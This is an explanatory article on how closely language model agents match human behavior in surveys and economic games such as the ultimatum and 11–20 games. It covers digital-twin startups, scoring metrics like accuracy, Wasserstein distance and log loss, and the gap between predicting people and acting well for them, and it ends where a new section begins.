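# Fidelity to human behavior as a target for language model agents

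## Why language models are compared with people

A language model is a computer program that predicts text. Since about 2022, researchers have given these programs the surveys and laboratory games that social scientists give to people, and have measured how closely the programs' choices or predictions match what people chose in the same situation. This match is called fidelity, or "behavioral alignment" in several papers. Fidelity is a descriptive measure because it compares the model with how people act. A normative measure would compare it with how people should act, which is different when people err, discriminate or lie. A social scientist who wants a cheap substitute for human subjects needs high fidelity, but someone who gives a program their money and asks it to bargain may need something else.

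### Models, agents and personas

*Out of One, Many* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2022) describes GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released in 2020, as a conditional probability distribution. Given the text so far, the model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or a piece of one). For example, "home" is more likely than "bananas" after "Can you come", but less likely after "Can you eat". The program draws one token, adds it to the text and repeats.

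A model with only this training is a base model. It continues text and has no particular tendency to do what a user asks. Joon Sung Park, who built simulations with GPT-3 as a doctoral student at Stanford, said in a Sequoia Capital podcast interview, *Simulating Humans at Scale*, that the early model did not follow instructions and that his team needed odd prompting tricks to get what they wanted. In post-training, developers train the base model further to follow instructions, to please human raters or to reason correctly. The result is a post-trained model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude.

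A persona prompt describes the person whose answer the researcher wants. Argyle and colleagues wrote theirs in the first person: "Ideologically, I describe myself as conservative. Politically, I am a strong Republican." The question follows, and the model continues the text.

A language model agent is a language model inside a program that turns its output into actions. An agent in a laboratory game may need only a prompt that states the rules and a program that reads the model's reply as a move. Other agents are more complex. In Smallville, a simulated town that Park and colleagues built in 2023, each of the 25 agents had a persona, a memory and routines for planning and reflection. The agent that played a café owner organized a Valentine's Day party, and several other agents attended.

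### Four games

Much of the comparison between language models and people uses four games from experimental economics. People depart from the textbook prediction in all four, so researchers can use the games to distinguish a model that matches people from one that matches theory. The predictions assume that players care only about their own money and play a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy.

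In the dictator game, one player divides a sum with a second player, who has no say. A dictator who cares only about money keeps everything. Engel's 2011 meta-analysis found that dictators gave 28.3% of the sum on average, and that 64% of them gave something.

In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers a responder a share of a sum of money. If the responder accepts, each gets the proposed amount; if the responder rejects, neither gets anything. A responder who wants only money should accept any positive offer, and a proposer who expects this should offer the smallest amount possible. The game has many Nash equilibria, including an even split that the responder enforces by threatening to refuse anything less. Theorists predict the smallest offer by using subgame-perfect equilibrium, a refinement that excludes threats the responder would lose money by carrying out. Real players behave differently.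 *How Much Is Our Fairness Worth*, an experiment on the effect of raising the stakes, reports that mean offers usually lie between 40% and 50%, half is the most common offer, and responders reject offers of 20% or less more than half the time. Proposers mostly avoid such low offers, so the overall rejection rate was only about 16% in a 2004 meta-analysis by Oosterbeek and colleagues.

In the version of the trust game that *Gossip in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games* describes, a trustor receives 100 units and sends any number of them to a trustee. The experimenter triples the amount sent, and the trustee then decides how much to give back. A self-interested trustee has no reason to return anything, so a trustor who foresees this sends nothing, and the pair forgo the gain from tripling. *Outcomes and expectations in dilemmas of trust* calls such predictions pessimistic and notes that they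 do not describe real behavior, even when the players will never meet again. *The determinants of trust*, a study of representative samples in six rich countries, found that trustors sent 6 of their 10 units on average and that only 5% sent nothing. Trustees returned 34% of the amount available to them. The study also cites a meta-analysis of 162 trust games in which trustors sent half their endowment on average.

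In the prisoner's dilemma, two players simultaneously choose whether to cooperate or defect. Suppose each earns $3 if both cooperate and $1 if both defect, while a lone defector earns $5 and leaves the other with nothing. Defecting pays more whatever the other player does ($5 against $3, or $1 against nothing), so mutual defection is the only equilibrium, even though both players would earn more by cooperating. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (Teo, 2026), a review of comparisons between models and people, gives a human cooperation rate of 37% in the one-shot game, citing Brookins and DeBacker. Cooperation varies with the payoffs, so this rate is only a reference point.

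These departures from theory are not all mistakes. A responder who turns down $10 out of $100 may prefer losing $10 to rewarding a stingy offer, and game theory allows for that preference. The textbook prediction wrongly assumes that people want only money, so it is one possible standard of good play among others.

### Where the practice began

Argyle and colleagues started from the common complaint that language models reproduce the prejudices in their training text. They proposed that a model contains many biases, each typical of some group of people, and that the right description can elicit the matching one. They used the term "algorithmic fidelity" to mean how closely the relationships between ideas, attitudes and social context in a model mirror those in human subgroups. On this view, biases that engineers would normally try to remove are part of what makes a model useful for simulating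 people.

"Out of One, Many" tested GPT-3 by producing silicon samples, which are sets of survey answers that a model generates from descriptions of respondents. The study gave GPT-3 a backstory for each participant in the American National Election Studies of 2012, 2016 and 2020, and had it complete a sentence about how that person voted. The model's estimate of the Republican share for 2016 was 43.2%, compared with 47.7% among the actual respondents. Its predictions for individuals matched their reported votes in 85% to 89% of cases. In a separate test, 2,873 evaluators read short lists of words that people or GPT-3 had written to describe Republicans and Democrats. The evaluators judged 61.7% of the human lists and 61.2% of the GPT-3 lists to be written by people.

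The voting result is less impressive than the average suggests. Agreement reached 97% for strong partisans, but the backstories included party identification, so a much simpler rule might have done as well. For independents, agreement was between 53% and 62%, not far from chance. Argyle and colleagues also warned that algorithmic fidelity does not mean a model can simulate a specific individual.

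*Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (Horton, Filippas and Manning, 2023) introduced a similar idea in economics. It proposed *homo silicus* as a counterpart to *homo economicus*, the rational actor of economic theory. Economists give *homo economicus* preferences and information, then deduce what it will do. For *homo silicus*, they write these into a prompt, run the model and observe the result. The first draft used GPT-3, and a February 2026 revision repeats the exercise with newer models.

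One experiment by Horton and colleagues concerns a hardware store that raises the price of snow shovels from $15 to $20 after a storm. In the original 1986 survey, about 82% of respondents called this unfair. The researchers gave GPT-4 personas ranging from socialist to libertarian and varied the new price. Larger increases drew harsher judgments, and right-leaning personas were more tolerant of them. Such variations are appealing because they let the researchers ask questions that the original survey had left out, in minutes and for almost nothing.

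Horton and colleagues also had models play dictator games, each a choice between two fixed divisions of money. Without a persona, the models chose quite differently from people, even though the original experiment was almost certainly in their training data. Llama-3-70B leaned toward selfish choices, while GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek favored the largest total payoff. When given a persona, such as "You only care about your own payoff", the models followed it almost perfectly. Horton and colleagues then searched for the mixture of personas that best reproduced the human choices. For GPT-4o it was 53% self-interested, 37% concerned with the total and 10% averse to inequality. On a new set of two-stage games, such mixtures had a mean squared error of 0.094, compared with 0.182 for models without personas.

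That step turned fidelity from something researchers checked before trusting a simulation into something they could deliberately improve. Horton and colleagues still hold that findings from such simulations need confirmation with real people. They also have a financial stake in the method through Expected Parrot, whose website hosts their simulation code.

### A market for simulated people

Companies now sell what these papers proposed. On July 30, 2026, Simile, a year-old startup in Palo Alto that Park runs, announced $200 million in new funding at a $2 billion valuation, according to The Star's *To know what your customers think, just ask their AI twins* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times story. The company had raised $100 million less than six months before. It sells access to panels of digital twins, which are models that each have data about one real person and answer as that person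 would. Simile built its first version from two-hour interviews with 1,000 people and later added data from the polling firm Gallup and other partners. Clients choose a population to question and pay more for larger panels. The pharmacy chain CVS Health used 400,000 twins to study why patients fail to take their medicine.

Simile says its answers are 85% to 99% accurate, depending on the question and the population. Dina (2026), in *Simile raises $200M to survey AI ‘twins’ of real consumers*, points out that these figures are the company's own. Investors have also backed a rival, Aaru, which is valued at nearly $1 billion according to Newcomer, a technology newsletter. Banks have started testing products and advertising on synthetic customers. PYMNTS's *Simile Raises $200 Million for AI Digital Twin Service* mentions U.S. Bank among them, and warns that synthetic data can repeat historical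 biases on a larger scale and make them harder to detect.

Simile's *The Simulation Company* gives the firm's aim as "a foundation model that predicts human behavior in any situation". In Latent Space's *Simulation*, another podcast interview, Park contrasted his models with those of the leading laboratories, which aim at rational solutions to objective problems. He said Simile wants models "as dumb as I am" that make the same mistakes he does. In his other example, which did not involve a mistake, he used to walk 40 minutes home from campus because it helped him think, but a model that looked for the efficient route would have called a car.

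Fidelity to human behavior is the correct goal for a forecast. Liang (2025), in *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models*, describes prediction as a search for the rule with the smallest average error against observed outcomes. That error is calculated the same way whether or not the people observed chose wisely.

### Simulators and delegates

Simile's twins are simulators, models that people use to predict or act out what others would do. A delegate is a model that acts or advises on behalf of a real person, with real consequences. Investors also fund delegates. Instinct, which makes an everyday personal assistant, raised $1 billion at a $10 billion valuation (Dotson, *Everyday personal AI assistant startup Instinct raises $1B at $10B valuation*, September 2026).

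The same output can be right when a model predicts a person's behavior and wrong when it acts on that person's behalf. For example, two strangers play a single ultimatum game over $100, and the proposer offers $20. If a researcher asks a model what the responder will do, "reject" is the better guess, since people turn down offers of that size more than half the time, and a model that gives this answer scores well. If the responder has instead left the decision to the model, "reject" is just as faithful to the same human data, but the responder loses the $20.

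Whether turning down the $20 was a bad decision depends on what the agent's owner wanted. An owner who told the agent to earn as much as possible would have reason to complain, but one who would rather lose $20 than accept a mean offer would not. This is a question of soundness, which is how well a choice or argument meets a stated standard, such as consistency, correct belief, best response or honesty, regardless of what people do. Researchers can measure fidelity with human data alone, but they can measure soundness only after someone has said what the agent is for.

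Delegates still benefit from knowing how people behave. If an agent makes the offer in the same game, its best response, the choice that earns most against what the other players actually do, is probably far from the textbook one. An offer of $20 leaves the owner with $80 less than half the time, so it earns under $40 on average, while an even split earns $50 whenever the responder accepts. An agent that predicts people well will therefore bargain better than one that assumes they care only about money. Park similarly told Latent Space that an assistant that buys him a Hawaiian pizza has failed, because he dislikes pineapple and a good model of its user would have included that. In both cases the agent uses a prediction to help it decide, whereas the agent that rejected the $20 just did what it predicted a person would do.

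A simulator forecasts better when it matches the people it represents more closely, but a closer match can make a delegate worse. Whether it does depends largely on how far the choices of the people it is matched to fall short of the standard its owner would set, and on whether developers who train or select for the match reproduce those shortcomings in the agent's behavior.

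## How a match with human choices is scored

Researchers use several scores to measure fidelity, and these can rank the same agents in opposite orders. The scores measure how well a model matches the most common human choice, the full spread of choices, the choices of particular people, or the way choices change in an experiment. The 11–20 money request game is a convenient example because it is simple enough to work out most of the scores by hand.

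### The 11–20 game

In *The 11–20 Money Request Game*, Arad and Rubinstein (2012) asked pairs of players to each request a whole number of shekels between 11 and 20. Each player receives the amount requested, and a player who asks for exactly one shekel less than the other also receives a bonus of 20. For example, if one player asks for 19 and the other asks for 20, the first gets 39 shekels and the second still gets 20. The bonus costs the opponent nothing, so players have little reason to weigh fairness against profit, unlike in the ultimatum game.

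Arad and Rubinstein wanted to find out how many steps ahead people reason. A player who ignores the opponent will probably ask for 20, the largest amount. One who expects the opponent to ask for 20 will ask for 19, one who expects 19 will ask for 18, and so on. Economists call this level-k reasoning, where k is the number of steps.

The players were 108 economics undergraduates at Tel Aviv University who had not studied game theory. Each played once, for real money, against a random opponent. The table gives their requests and the equilibrium, both in whole percentages.

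| Request | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 15 | 16 | 17 | 18 | 19 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (%) | 4 | 0 | 3 | 6 | 1 | 6 | 32 | 30 | 12 | 6 |
| Equilibrium (%) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 25 | 25 | 20 | 15 | 10 | 5 |

About three quarters of the players asked for 17, 18 or 19, which takes one to three steps of reasoning. The pattern seems stable. Goeree, Louis and Zhang (2016), in *Noisy Introspection in the “11–20” Game*, repeated the game with 72 students in Zurich and found 77% of choices in the same range.

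The equilibrium is a random mixture because an opponent can undercut any predictable request. Its percentages make every request from 15 to 20 equally profitable. Against an equilibrium player, a request of 19 earns 19 plus a 5% chance of the bonus, or 20 shekels on average. A request of 15 earns 15 plus a 25% chance of the bonus, which is also 20. Smaller requests earn less, so neither player can gain by changing strategy.

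We can compare the scores using three simple agents. The first copies the population perfectly, drawing each request at random with the same frequencies as the human players. The second draws requests with the equilibrium frequencies, and the third always asks for 17.

### Agreement with each person

The most direct score is accuracy per person, the share of answers on which the model and the person agree:

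accuracy = number of matching answers ÷ number of answers

Suppose an evaluator compares each agent's request with that of a randomly chosen human player. The agent that always asks for 17 matches 32% of the time. The perfect copy matches 22% of the time, which is the probability that two independent draws from the human frequencies are the same (0.04² + 0.03² + 0.06² and so on). The equilibrium player matches 14% of the time.

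When a model knows nothing about the individual, it maximizes accuracy by always giving the most common answer, so an agent with no variety scores higher than one that reproduces the population exactly. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024, since revised with newer models) compared simulated answers with those of 1,052 Americans on the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of attitudes. Random guessing was right 35% of the time, but giving everyone the sample's most common answer was right 59.3% of the time. An accuracy of 60% on that survey is therefore almost no evidence that a model can distinguish one person from another.

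Exact agreement is too strict for numerical answers, since a guess of 61 is nearly right if the person said 60. Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Twin-2K-500*, a public dataset for testing digital twins, gave partial credit:

accuracy = 1 − |model's answer − person's answer| ÷ range of possible answers

If a person answers 60 on a scale from 0 to 100 and the twin answers 75, the accuracy is 0.85. Under this formula, a model can score fairly well by avoiding extreme answers. A twin that answers 50 to everything never scores below 0.5, and it scores much higher if most people answer near the middle.

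Correlation is an alternative, and researchers calculate it in two ways. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) uses both. An item-level correlation measures whether the twins with higher answers to a single question belong to the people with higher answers. A profile correlation measures whether one twin's answers rise and fall across questions as that person's do.

Neither correlation changes if all the twins' answers shift up or down by the same amount. If three people answer 2, 3 and 4 and their twins answer 3, 4 and 5, the item-level correlation is 1 even though every twin's answer is one point too high. Profile correlations can also be high for a model that only reproduces the average person's answers, because most people tend to agree more with the same statements. In the study by Park and colleagues, simulations built from demographic descriptions had an average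 profile correlation of 0.73 on five personality traits, but their average error, 0.65 points on a five-point scale, was no smaller than the error from giving everyone the sample mean.

### Accuracy relative to people's own consistency

People do not always give the same answer twice, so perfect accuracy is not a realistic target. Park and colleagues asked their participants the same questions again two weeks later and found that they repeated 79.5% of their General Social Survey answers. Researchers can divide the model's accuracy by this figure:

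normalized accuracy = model's accuracy ÷ people's test-retest consistency

One of the simulations, based on a two-hour interview with each participant, was right 69.4% of the time. Dividing that by the participants' own consistency, 79.5%, gives a score of about 0.87. Toubia and colleagues quote a score of this kind from an earlier version of the study, in which simulated people reproduced answers "85% as accurately" as the participants did themselves. This means that about 68% of the answers were correct, not 85%, because the participants' own consistency was around 80%.

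Normalization also flatters weak models. Giving everyone the most common answer has a normalized accuracy of 0.75 on the same data (59.3 ÷ 79.5). A measure that Liang describes, called completeness, avoids this by placing the model between a naive baseline and the best achievable result:

completeness = (baseline error − model error) ÷ (baseline error − best achievable error)

If the most common answer is the baseline and the retest stands in for the best achievable result, the error is 40.7% for the baseline, 30.6% for the interview simulation and 20.5% for the retest. The simulation's completeness is then 10.1 ÷ 20.2, or 0.50. It is 87% as consistent with people's answers as they are themselves, and it closes half the gap between the baseline and the retest. The second figure is more useful to a buyer who wants to know what the interviews add. The revised version of the study reports raw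 accuracy next to the retest figure and moves the normalized scores to a supplementary table.

Retest consistency is a useful benchmark but not a true ceiling, because a model can exceed it. If a person says yes to a question with 80% probability each time, independently, they give the same answer twice only 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). A model that always predicts yes is right 80% of the time, so its normalized accuracy is about 1.18 (0.80/0.68). The same arithmetic applies in the 11–20 game, where always asking for 17 agrees with people more often than a second sample of people would.

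Retest figures also depend on the scoring rule. Toubia and colleagues gave partial credit for near misses and found an average consistency of 81.72% across 17 tasks. The other study's similar figure of 79.5% counts only exact matches.

### Distance between distributions

A pollster may need only the totals to be right, not each person's answer. In that case, researchers compare the distribution of the model's answers with the distribution of people's answers.

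The Wasserstein distance, or earth mover's distance, is the average distance that answers would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. For answers on an evenly spaced scale, it is

W = Σ |F(k) − G(k)|

where F(k) and G(k) are the shares of people and of model answers at or below k, and the sum runs over all values of k. In the 11–20 game, 20% of people ask for 16 or less, compared with 50% of equilibrium requests, so k = 16 contributes 0.30. Adding up the other values gives a distance of 0.91 shekels for the equilibrium player. The distance is 1.34 for the agent that always asks for 17 and zero for the perfect copy.

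The Jensen-Shannon divergence compares probabilities instead of positions. It starts from the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far a distribution q is from a distribution p:

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(x) ln [p(x) ÷ q(x)]

This is infinite if q gives no probability to something that happens under p. The Jensen-Shannon divergence avoids the problem by comparing both distributions with their average, m:

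JS(p, q) = ½ KL(p‖m) + ½ KL(q‖m)

The Jensen-Shannon divergence is zero for identical distributions and 0.693 (the natural logarithm of 2) for distributions that do not overlap. Some researchers use base-2 logarithms, which make the maximum 1, or take the square root, so values from different papers may not be comparable. In natural logarithms, the equilibrium player's divergence from the human players is 0.166, and the divergence of the agent that always asks for 17 is 0.328.

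The Jensen-Shannon divergence does not depend on the order of the answers. Since 6% of people asked for 14 shekels and 6% asked for 16, an agent that always asks for 14 has the same divergence, 0.578, as one that always asks for 16. Their Wasserstein distances are 3.40 and 1.94 shekels respectively, because 16 is much closer to what most people asked for. Leaving out the order is no drawback for answers that have no natural order, such as which party a person votes for.

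When samples are small, even two groups of people will differ somewhat by chance. Gao, Burtch and colleagues (2024), in *Take Caution in Using LLMs as Human Surrogates*, allowed for this when they compared language models with Arad and Rubinstein's players. They pooled the human and model choices, randomly relabeled them as human or model 10,000 times, and recalculated the Jensen-Shannon divergence each time. If very few of these divergences are as large as the original, the difference between the humans and the model is unlikely to be due to chance. The test gives stronger evidence of a mismatch than of a match, because 108 people are too few to reveal small differences.

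Matching each question separately can also leave the respondents themselves unrealistic. Suppose half of a population is religious and attends services every week, and the other half does neither. A generator that draws each answer independently gets both totals right, but half of its respondents are atheists who go to church every week or believers who never go. Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, propose a score for this. They treat each person's complete set of answers as a point and measure the distance from each human respondent to the nearest simulated one:

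respondent coverage gap = 95th percentile of human-to-simulated distances ÷ 95th percentile of human-to-human distances

A value near 1 means the simulated sample covers the population about as well as another human sample would. On 100 questions from the World Values Survey, the generator that draws each answer independently scored 1.16. The six language models in the main comparison scored between 1.20 and 1.28, so they covered the population less well than a method that doesn't model individual people. The independent generator had an advantage, since Kumagae and Kaneko gave it the true human frequencies for each question, but its score still shows that good totals are a weak test of a simulation.

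### Correlation of treatment effects

Social scientists often want to know how much a change in circumstances alters behavior, and not how people behave in general. They divide participants at random into a treatment group and a control group, and commonly express the result as Cohen's d:

d = (treatment mean − control mean) ÷ standard deviation of the answers

To score a simulation, researchers run several experiments on both people and the model and correlate the two lists of effects. Suppose the effects are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 among people and 0.5, 1.0 and 2.0 in the simulation. The correlation is 1 because the two lists are proportional, even though every simulated effect is five times as large as the human one.

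This is close to what Park and colleagues found. Across five experiments, the effects in their best-informed simulations had a correlation of 0.92 with the human effects, but the median simulated effect was 4.9 times the human one. With so few experiments, one large effect can dominate the correlation. The inflation matters because the number of participants an experiment needs is roughly proportional to 1/d², where d is the effect size. A researcher who planned a study from an effect 4.9 times too large would recruit about one twenty-fourth of the people required.

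Simulated effect sizes can be too large partly because simulated people are too much alike. This makes the standard deviation too small, which inflates d even when the difference in means is correct. Errors that are the same in both groups cancel out, so a model that overstates everyone's generosity by the same amount still gets the treatment effect right. A correlation between simulated and human effects is therefore suitable for choosing which interventions to test first, but not for estimating how much people will give.

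### Log loss

The scores so far treat the model's output as answers. Log loss uses the probability that the model gave to the choice a person actually made:

log loss = −ln q(x)

The loss for a single choice is −ln q(x), where x is the person's choice and q(x) is the probability the model assigned to it. If a player asks for 18 and the model assigned that request a probability of 30%, the loss is 1.20. If the probability was 5%, the loss is 3.00. Evaluators average the loss over many choices, and a lower average is better.

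Let p(x) be the share of people who choose x. The expected log loss is then

L = −Σ p(x) ln q(x)

Adding and subtracting Σ p(x) ln p(x) splits this into two parts:

L = −Σ p(x) ln p(x) + Σ p(x) ln [p(x) ÷ q(x)] = H(p) + KL(p‖q)

The first part, H(p), is the entropy of the human choices. It measures how varied they are and does not depend on the model. The second part is the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the model from the people, which is never negative. This follows from the fact that ln t is at most t − 1, with equality only at t = 1. Putting t = q(x) ÷ p(x) gives

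−KL(p‖q) = Σ p(x) ln [q(x) ÷ p(x)] ≤ Σ [q(x) − p(x)] ≤ 0

where the sums run over the choices that people actually make. Equality holds only when q and p are identical. Expected log loss is therefore lowest when the model copies the human distribution exactly, and any departure raises it, including a departure toward better choices.

If 70% of people answer an arithmetic question correctly and the other 30% all give the same wrong answer, a model that assigns a probability of 99% to the correct answer and 1% to the common mistake has an expected log loss of 1.39. A model that assigns them 70% and 30% has a loss of 0.61, the lowest possible. The second model predicts people's answers better, but if it answers the question by sampling from those probabilities, it is wrong 30% of the time.

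In the 11–20 game, the perfect copy's log loss is 1.77, which is the entropy of the human choices. The other two agents have infinite loss because they give zero probability to requests that some people made. Evaluators can avoid this by assuming a small rate of random play. If each agent picks a request uniformly at random one time in ten, the losses become 1.78 for the copy, 2.26 for the equilibrium player and 3.16 for the agent that always asks for 17. Guessing uniformly every time would score 2.30, so the equilibrium player is barely better than that. The agent that always asks for 17 has the worst loss of the three, although it had the highest accuracy.

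Describing a player in the prompt usually lowers the lowest achievable loss. The same decomposition then applies to players who fit that description, whose choices usually vary less than those of the whole population, and the best prediction is the distribution of choices in that group. Without an estimate of the entropy, a researcher who sees a loss of 1.5 still cannot tell whether the model is poor or the people are unpredictable. Liang explains that a simple lookup table can supply this estimate when the data contain many observations of each case, as laboratory data often do but most other data do not.

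Log loss also requires probabilities, but a conversation with a chatbot yields only answers. Evaluators can ask the model the same question many times and count its answers, or ask it to state its probabilities. Park and colleagues asked for stated probabilities for 200 participants and used the Brier score, which is the sum of squared differences between the stated probabilities and the actual outcome (1 for the chosen answer, 0 for the others). Like log loss, the Brier score is lowest on average when the model's probabilities equal the human frequencies, but it never exceeds 2, which limits how much one confident mistake can affect an average.

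### What the three agents earn

None of these scores depends on whether a choice was a good one. In the 11–20 game, that can be measured by what each request would earn on average against the human players. A request of x earns x shekels plus 20 times the share of people who asked for x + 1. Asking for 20 earns exactly 20 shekels. Asking for 19 earns an average of 20.2, 18 earns 20.4, 17 earns 23.0 and 16 earns 22.4, while requests of 15 or less earn at most 16.2. Goeree and colleagues give the same figures for requests of 17 to 20.

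An agent's mean earnings are the average of these amounts, weighted by how often it makes each request.

| Agent | Accuracy | Wasserstein distance | Jensen-Shannon divergence | Log loss | Mean earnings (shekels) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect copy | 22% | 0 | 0 | 1.77 | 20.3 |
| Equilibrium player | 14% | 0.91 | 0.166 | infinite | 20.3 |
| Always asks for 17 | 32% | 1.34 | 0.328 | infinite | 23.0 |

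Fidelity, equilibrium play and best response are different standards, and each agent meets one of them. The perfect copy matches the population but earns only a third of a shekel more than someone who always asks for 20. It copies people's bad requests along with their good ones, and 14% of its requests are for 15 or less, which earn between 11 and 16.2 shekels. The equilibrium player earns the same as the copy by coincidence. Its strategy would be sound against another equilibrium player, but half of its requests are for 15 or 16, and real people rarely ask for 16, so asking for 15 earns little. Always asking for 17 is the best response to these players, since 30% of them ask for 18.

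As in the ultimatum game, an agent earns more by responding to a forecast of what people do than by acting it out. Here, an agent that always requests 17 earns 2.7 shekels more on average than the copy, and the copy's own frequencies are enough to work out that 17 is the best request. A developer who selects agents by how closely their moves match people's would still choose the copy, unless the score was accuracy. Accuracy favors 17, but only because 17 happens to be the most common request.

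Best response also has limits as a standard. With only 108 players, the lead of 17 over 16 is too small to trust, but its lead over 20 is large enough. Asking for 17 is also a gamble that pays 37 shekels 30% of the time and 17 otherwise, so an owner who dislikes risk might prefer a certain 20. The best response also changes if many agents ask for 17. Once about 3% of opponents always do so, asking for 16 earns more, and once half do, asking for 17 earns no more than asking for 20. Two agents that both ask for 17 receive 17 shekels each, while two equilibrium players average 20.

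## What the economic games show

Language models have come close to people's average choices in some economic games, but they rarely reproduce the variety of those choices or the way people respond to one another. A model can also match the average without choosing as people do. It may recall a published result, its errors in different situations may cancel out, or it may play like one typical person when real players differ widely. Such a model can still correctly predict what people do in a familiar game, but it is less likely to predict what they will do under new rules.

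### A Turing test for moves

Mei, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *A Turing Test*, compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with 88,595 people, mostly college and high school students, who had played on the teaching platform MobLab. The study appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2024. It used the dictator, ultimatum and trust games, a five-round prisoner's dilemma, a public goods game and a bomb risk game. In the public goods game, four players choose how much money to put into a shared pot, and each gets back half of the total. In the bomb risk game, a player chooses how many of 100 boxes to open and loses everything if one of them contains the bomb. Each model played every role 30 times, for imaginary money.

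The test compares one move from the model with one from a randomly chosen person. The model wins if its move is more common among people and ties if the two are equally common. Averaged over the games, GPT-4 won or tied more often than a randomly chosen person would, so it passed, while GPT-3.5 failed.

GPT-4 did worse than a random person in two roles. In the first round of the prisoner's dilemma, 45% of people cooperated, but both models cooperated more than three quarters of the time. As a trustor, GPT-4 usually sent about half its money, while people tended to send much more or much less. Trustors in published experiments also send half on average, so comparing only the means might have suggested a match.

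The test has the same weakness as accuracy per person, which favored the agent that always asked for 17 in the 11–20 game. If 45% of people cooperate and 55% defect, an agent that always defects wins 45% of its comparisons, ties the rest and never loses. A perfect copy of the population wins about 25% and loses about 25%. Mei and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that always playing the most common move guarantees a win or a tie, and add that a judge who knew how the AI played could then always pick it out. Liang objects to the test on this ground, because a real imitation of people may also need to capture how they differ.

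GPT-4 offered exactly half in every session, both as dictator and as ultimatum proposer. Many people kept everything as dictator, but neither model ever did. Mei and colleagues argue that 30 answers from one chatbot are comparable to one person answering 30 times, not to 30 people. On that reading, GPT-4 passed as a plausible individual, which is a much weaker result than passing as a population.

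It is also unclear which individual the model represents. Liang notes that the chatbots in Mei and colleagues' study accepted ultimatum offers as low as $1 out of $100 when told to act as a mathematician, but mostly demanded $50 when told to act as a legislator.

### Models in the 11–20 game

Gao and colleagues chose the 11–20 game because they wanted one that models were unlikely to have memorized, and it is newer and less famous than the classics. Between February and April 2024 they ran 1,000 sessions with each of eight models: GPT-3.5, GPT-4, two versions of Claude 3 and four Llama models. The models mostly requested 19 or 20 shekels, whereas people favor 17 and 18. GPT-3.5 was the main exception, and its requests varied even more than people's. All eight distributions differed from the human one by more than chance could plausibly explain.

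Differing from human players did not help the models, because asking for 17 earns more against humans than asking for 19 or 20. Low fidelity to human behavior is therefore not evidence that a model is playing well.

Some of the models seem to have misunderstood the rules. When Gao and colleagues asked for reasons, the Claude models sometimes said that the bonus goes to the player who asks for one shekel more, when it goes to the player who asks for one less. Claude 3 Opus also explained its high requests as fairer to the other player, although the bonus costs that player nothing. GPT-4 attributed its request for 19 shekels to loss aversion, but this explanation is doubtful because its answers did not change in a version of the game where the cost of asking for less is fixed.

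Gao and colleagues then tried to make the models more human:

- Asking for step-by-step reasoning, telling the model to take a deep breath and saying that the task mattered for the user's career had very little effect on the largest models.
- Telling the model to act as a human or a rational player changed GPT-3.5's answers substantially, but made them less varied and put them at depths of reasoning that are rare among people.
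- Translating the rules also mattered. GPT-4 reasoned fewer steps ahead in Chinese than in English.
- Descriptions of 143 real Americans did not make the answers more varied or more human.
- Worked examples had a strong effect, but the models mostly copied them. Examples that chose 11, 12 or 13 produced answers near those numbers.

Giving GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the original paper to consult brought their requests closer to people's, but a significant difference remained. The only model that succeeded was a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had fine-tuned, or trained further, on the choices and reasons in that paper. Its requests were statistically indistinguishable from people's. This shows that a model can learn to reproduce a known distribution, but not whether it can match people's behavior in a game for which nobody has data.

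To test for memorization, the researchers also asked each model 100 times to reproduce the instructions for the 11–20 game and for the beauty contest, an older game in which players pick a number from 0 to 100 and the winner is the one closest to a fraction, usually two-thirds, of the average. The models reproduced the beauty contest's instructions correctly 75% to 100% of the time, but the highest rate for the 11–20 game was 2.9%. Earlier studies had found that models reason at least as deeply as people in the beauty contest, so their shallow reasoning in the 11–20 game suggests that familiarity helped them in the beauty contest.

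This evidence for recall is indirect, because the two games differ in more than how well known they are, and a model that can reproduce a game's rules may not have learned how people played it. Exposure also does not guarantee a match, as Horton and colleagues found with their dictator games. A match in a well-known game is still weak evidence about new games, because recall could explain it.

### Newer models

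Later models still show the mismatch, at least in bargaining. Polachek, Romano and Tonguc (2026), in *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games*, tested ten models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all released in 2025. They compared the models' ultimatum offers with those of villagers in northeast India, who had bargained over stakes of 20 to 20,000 rupees, the largest worth about 1,600 hours of local wages.

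An ultimatum proposer who worries about rejection should offer at least as much as a dictator would give. Only five of the ten models, including GPT-5.1, Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, offered more as proposers than they gave as dictators. The other five, including Sonnet 4.5, offered less to a player who could refuse than they gave to one who could not. A concern for fairness might explain equal amounts in both games, but it does not explain smaller offers in the ultimatum game.

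The villagers in the original experiment offered a smaller share as the stakes rose. Gemini 1.5 Pro was the only model whose share also fell steadily, but its offers were much lower than the villagers' at every stake. DeepSeek-R1's most common ultimatum offer was a single rupee, close to the textbook prediction. Four models were more generous than the villagers at every stake, two were less generous at every stake, and the other four were more generous at some stakes but not at others. The villagers are an unusual benchmark, however, because the wording of their instructions was meant to encourage low offers.

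Polachek and colleagues also added a sentence asking for human-like decisions. This raised most models' offers, including those of models that were already more generous than people, and so moved those models further from human behavior.

Teo's review of fifteen comparisons found that models are mostly fairer, more cooperative or closer to Nash equilibrium than people. These differences don't all point the same way, although the review calls their direction strikingly consistent. In a prisoner's dilemma, for example, extra cooperation moves a model away from equilibrium. A researcher therefore cannot apply a single correction to every model. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) compared 25 models across 38 games and found a forty-eight-fold range in cooperation rates.

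### One model like people, another like theory

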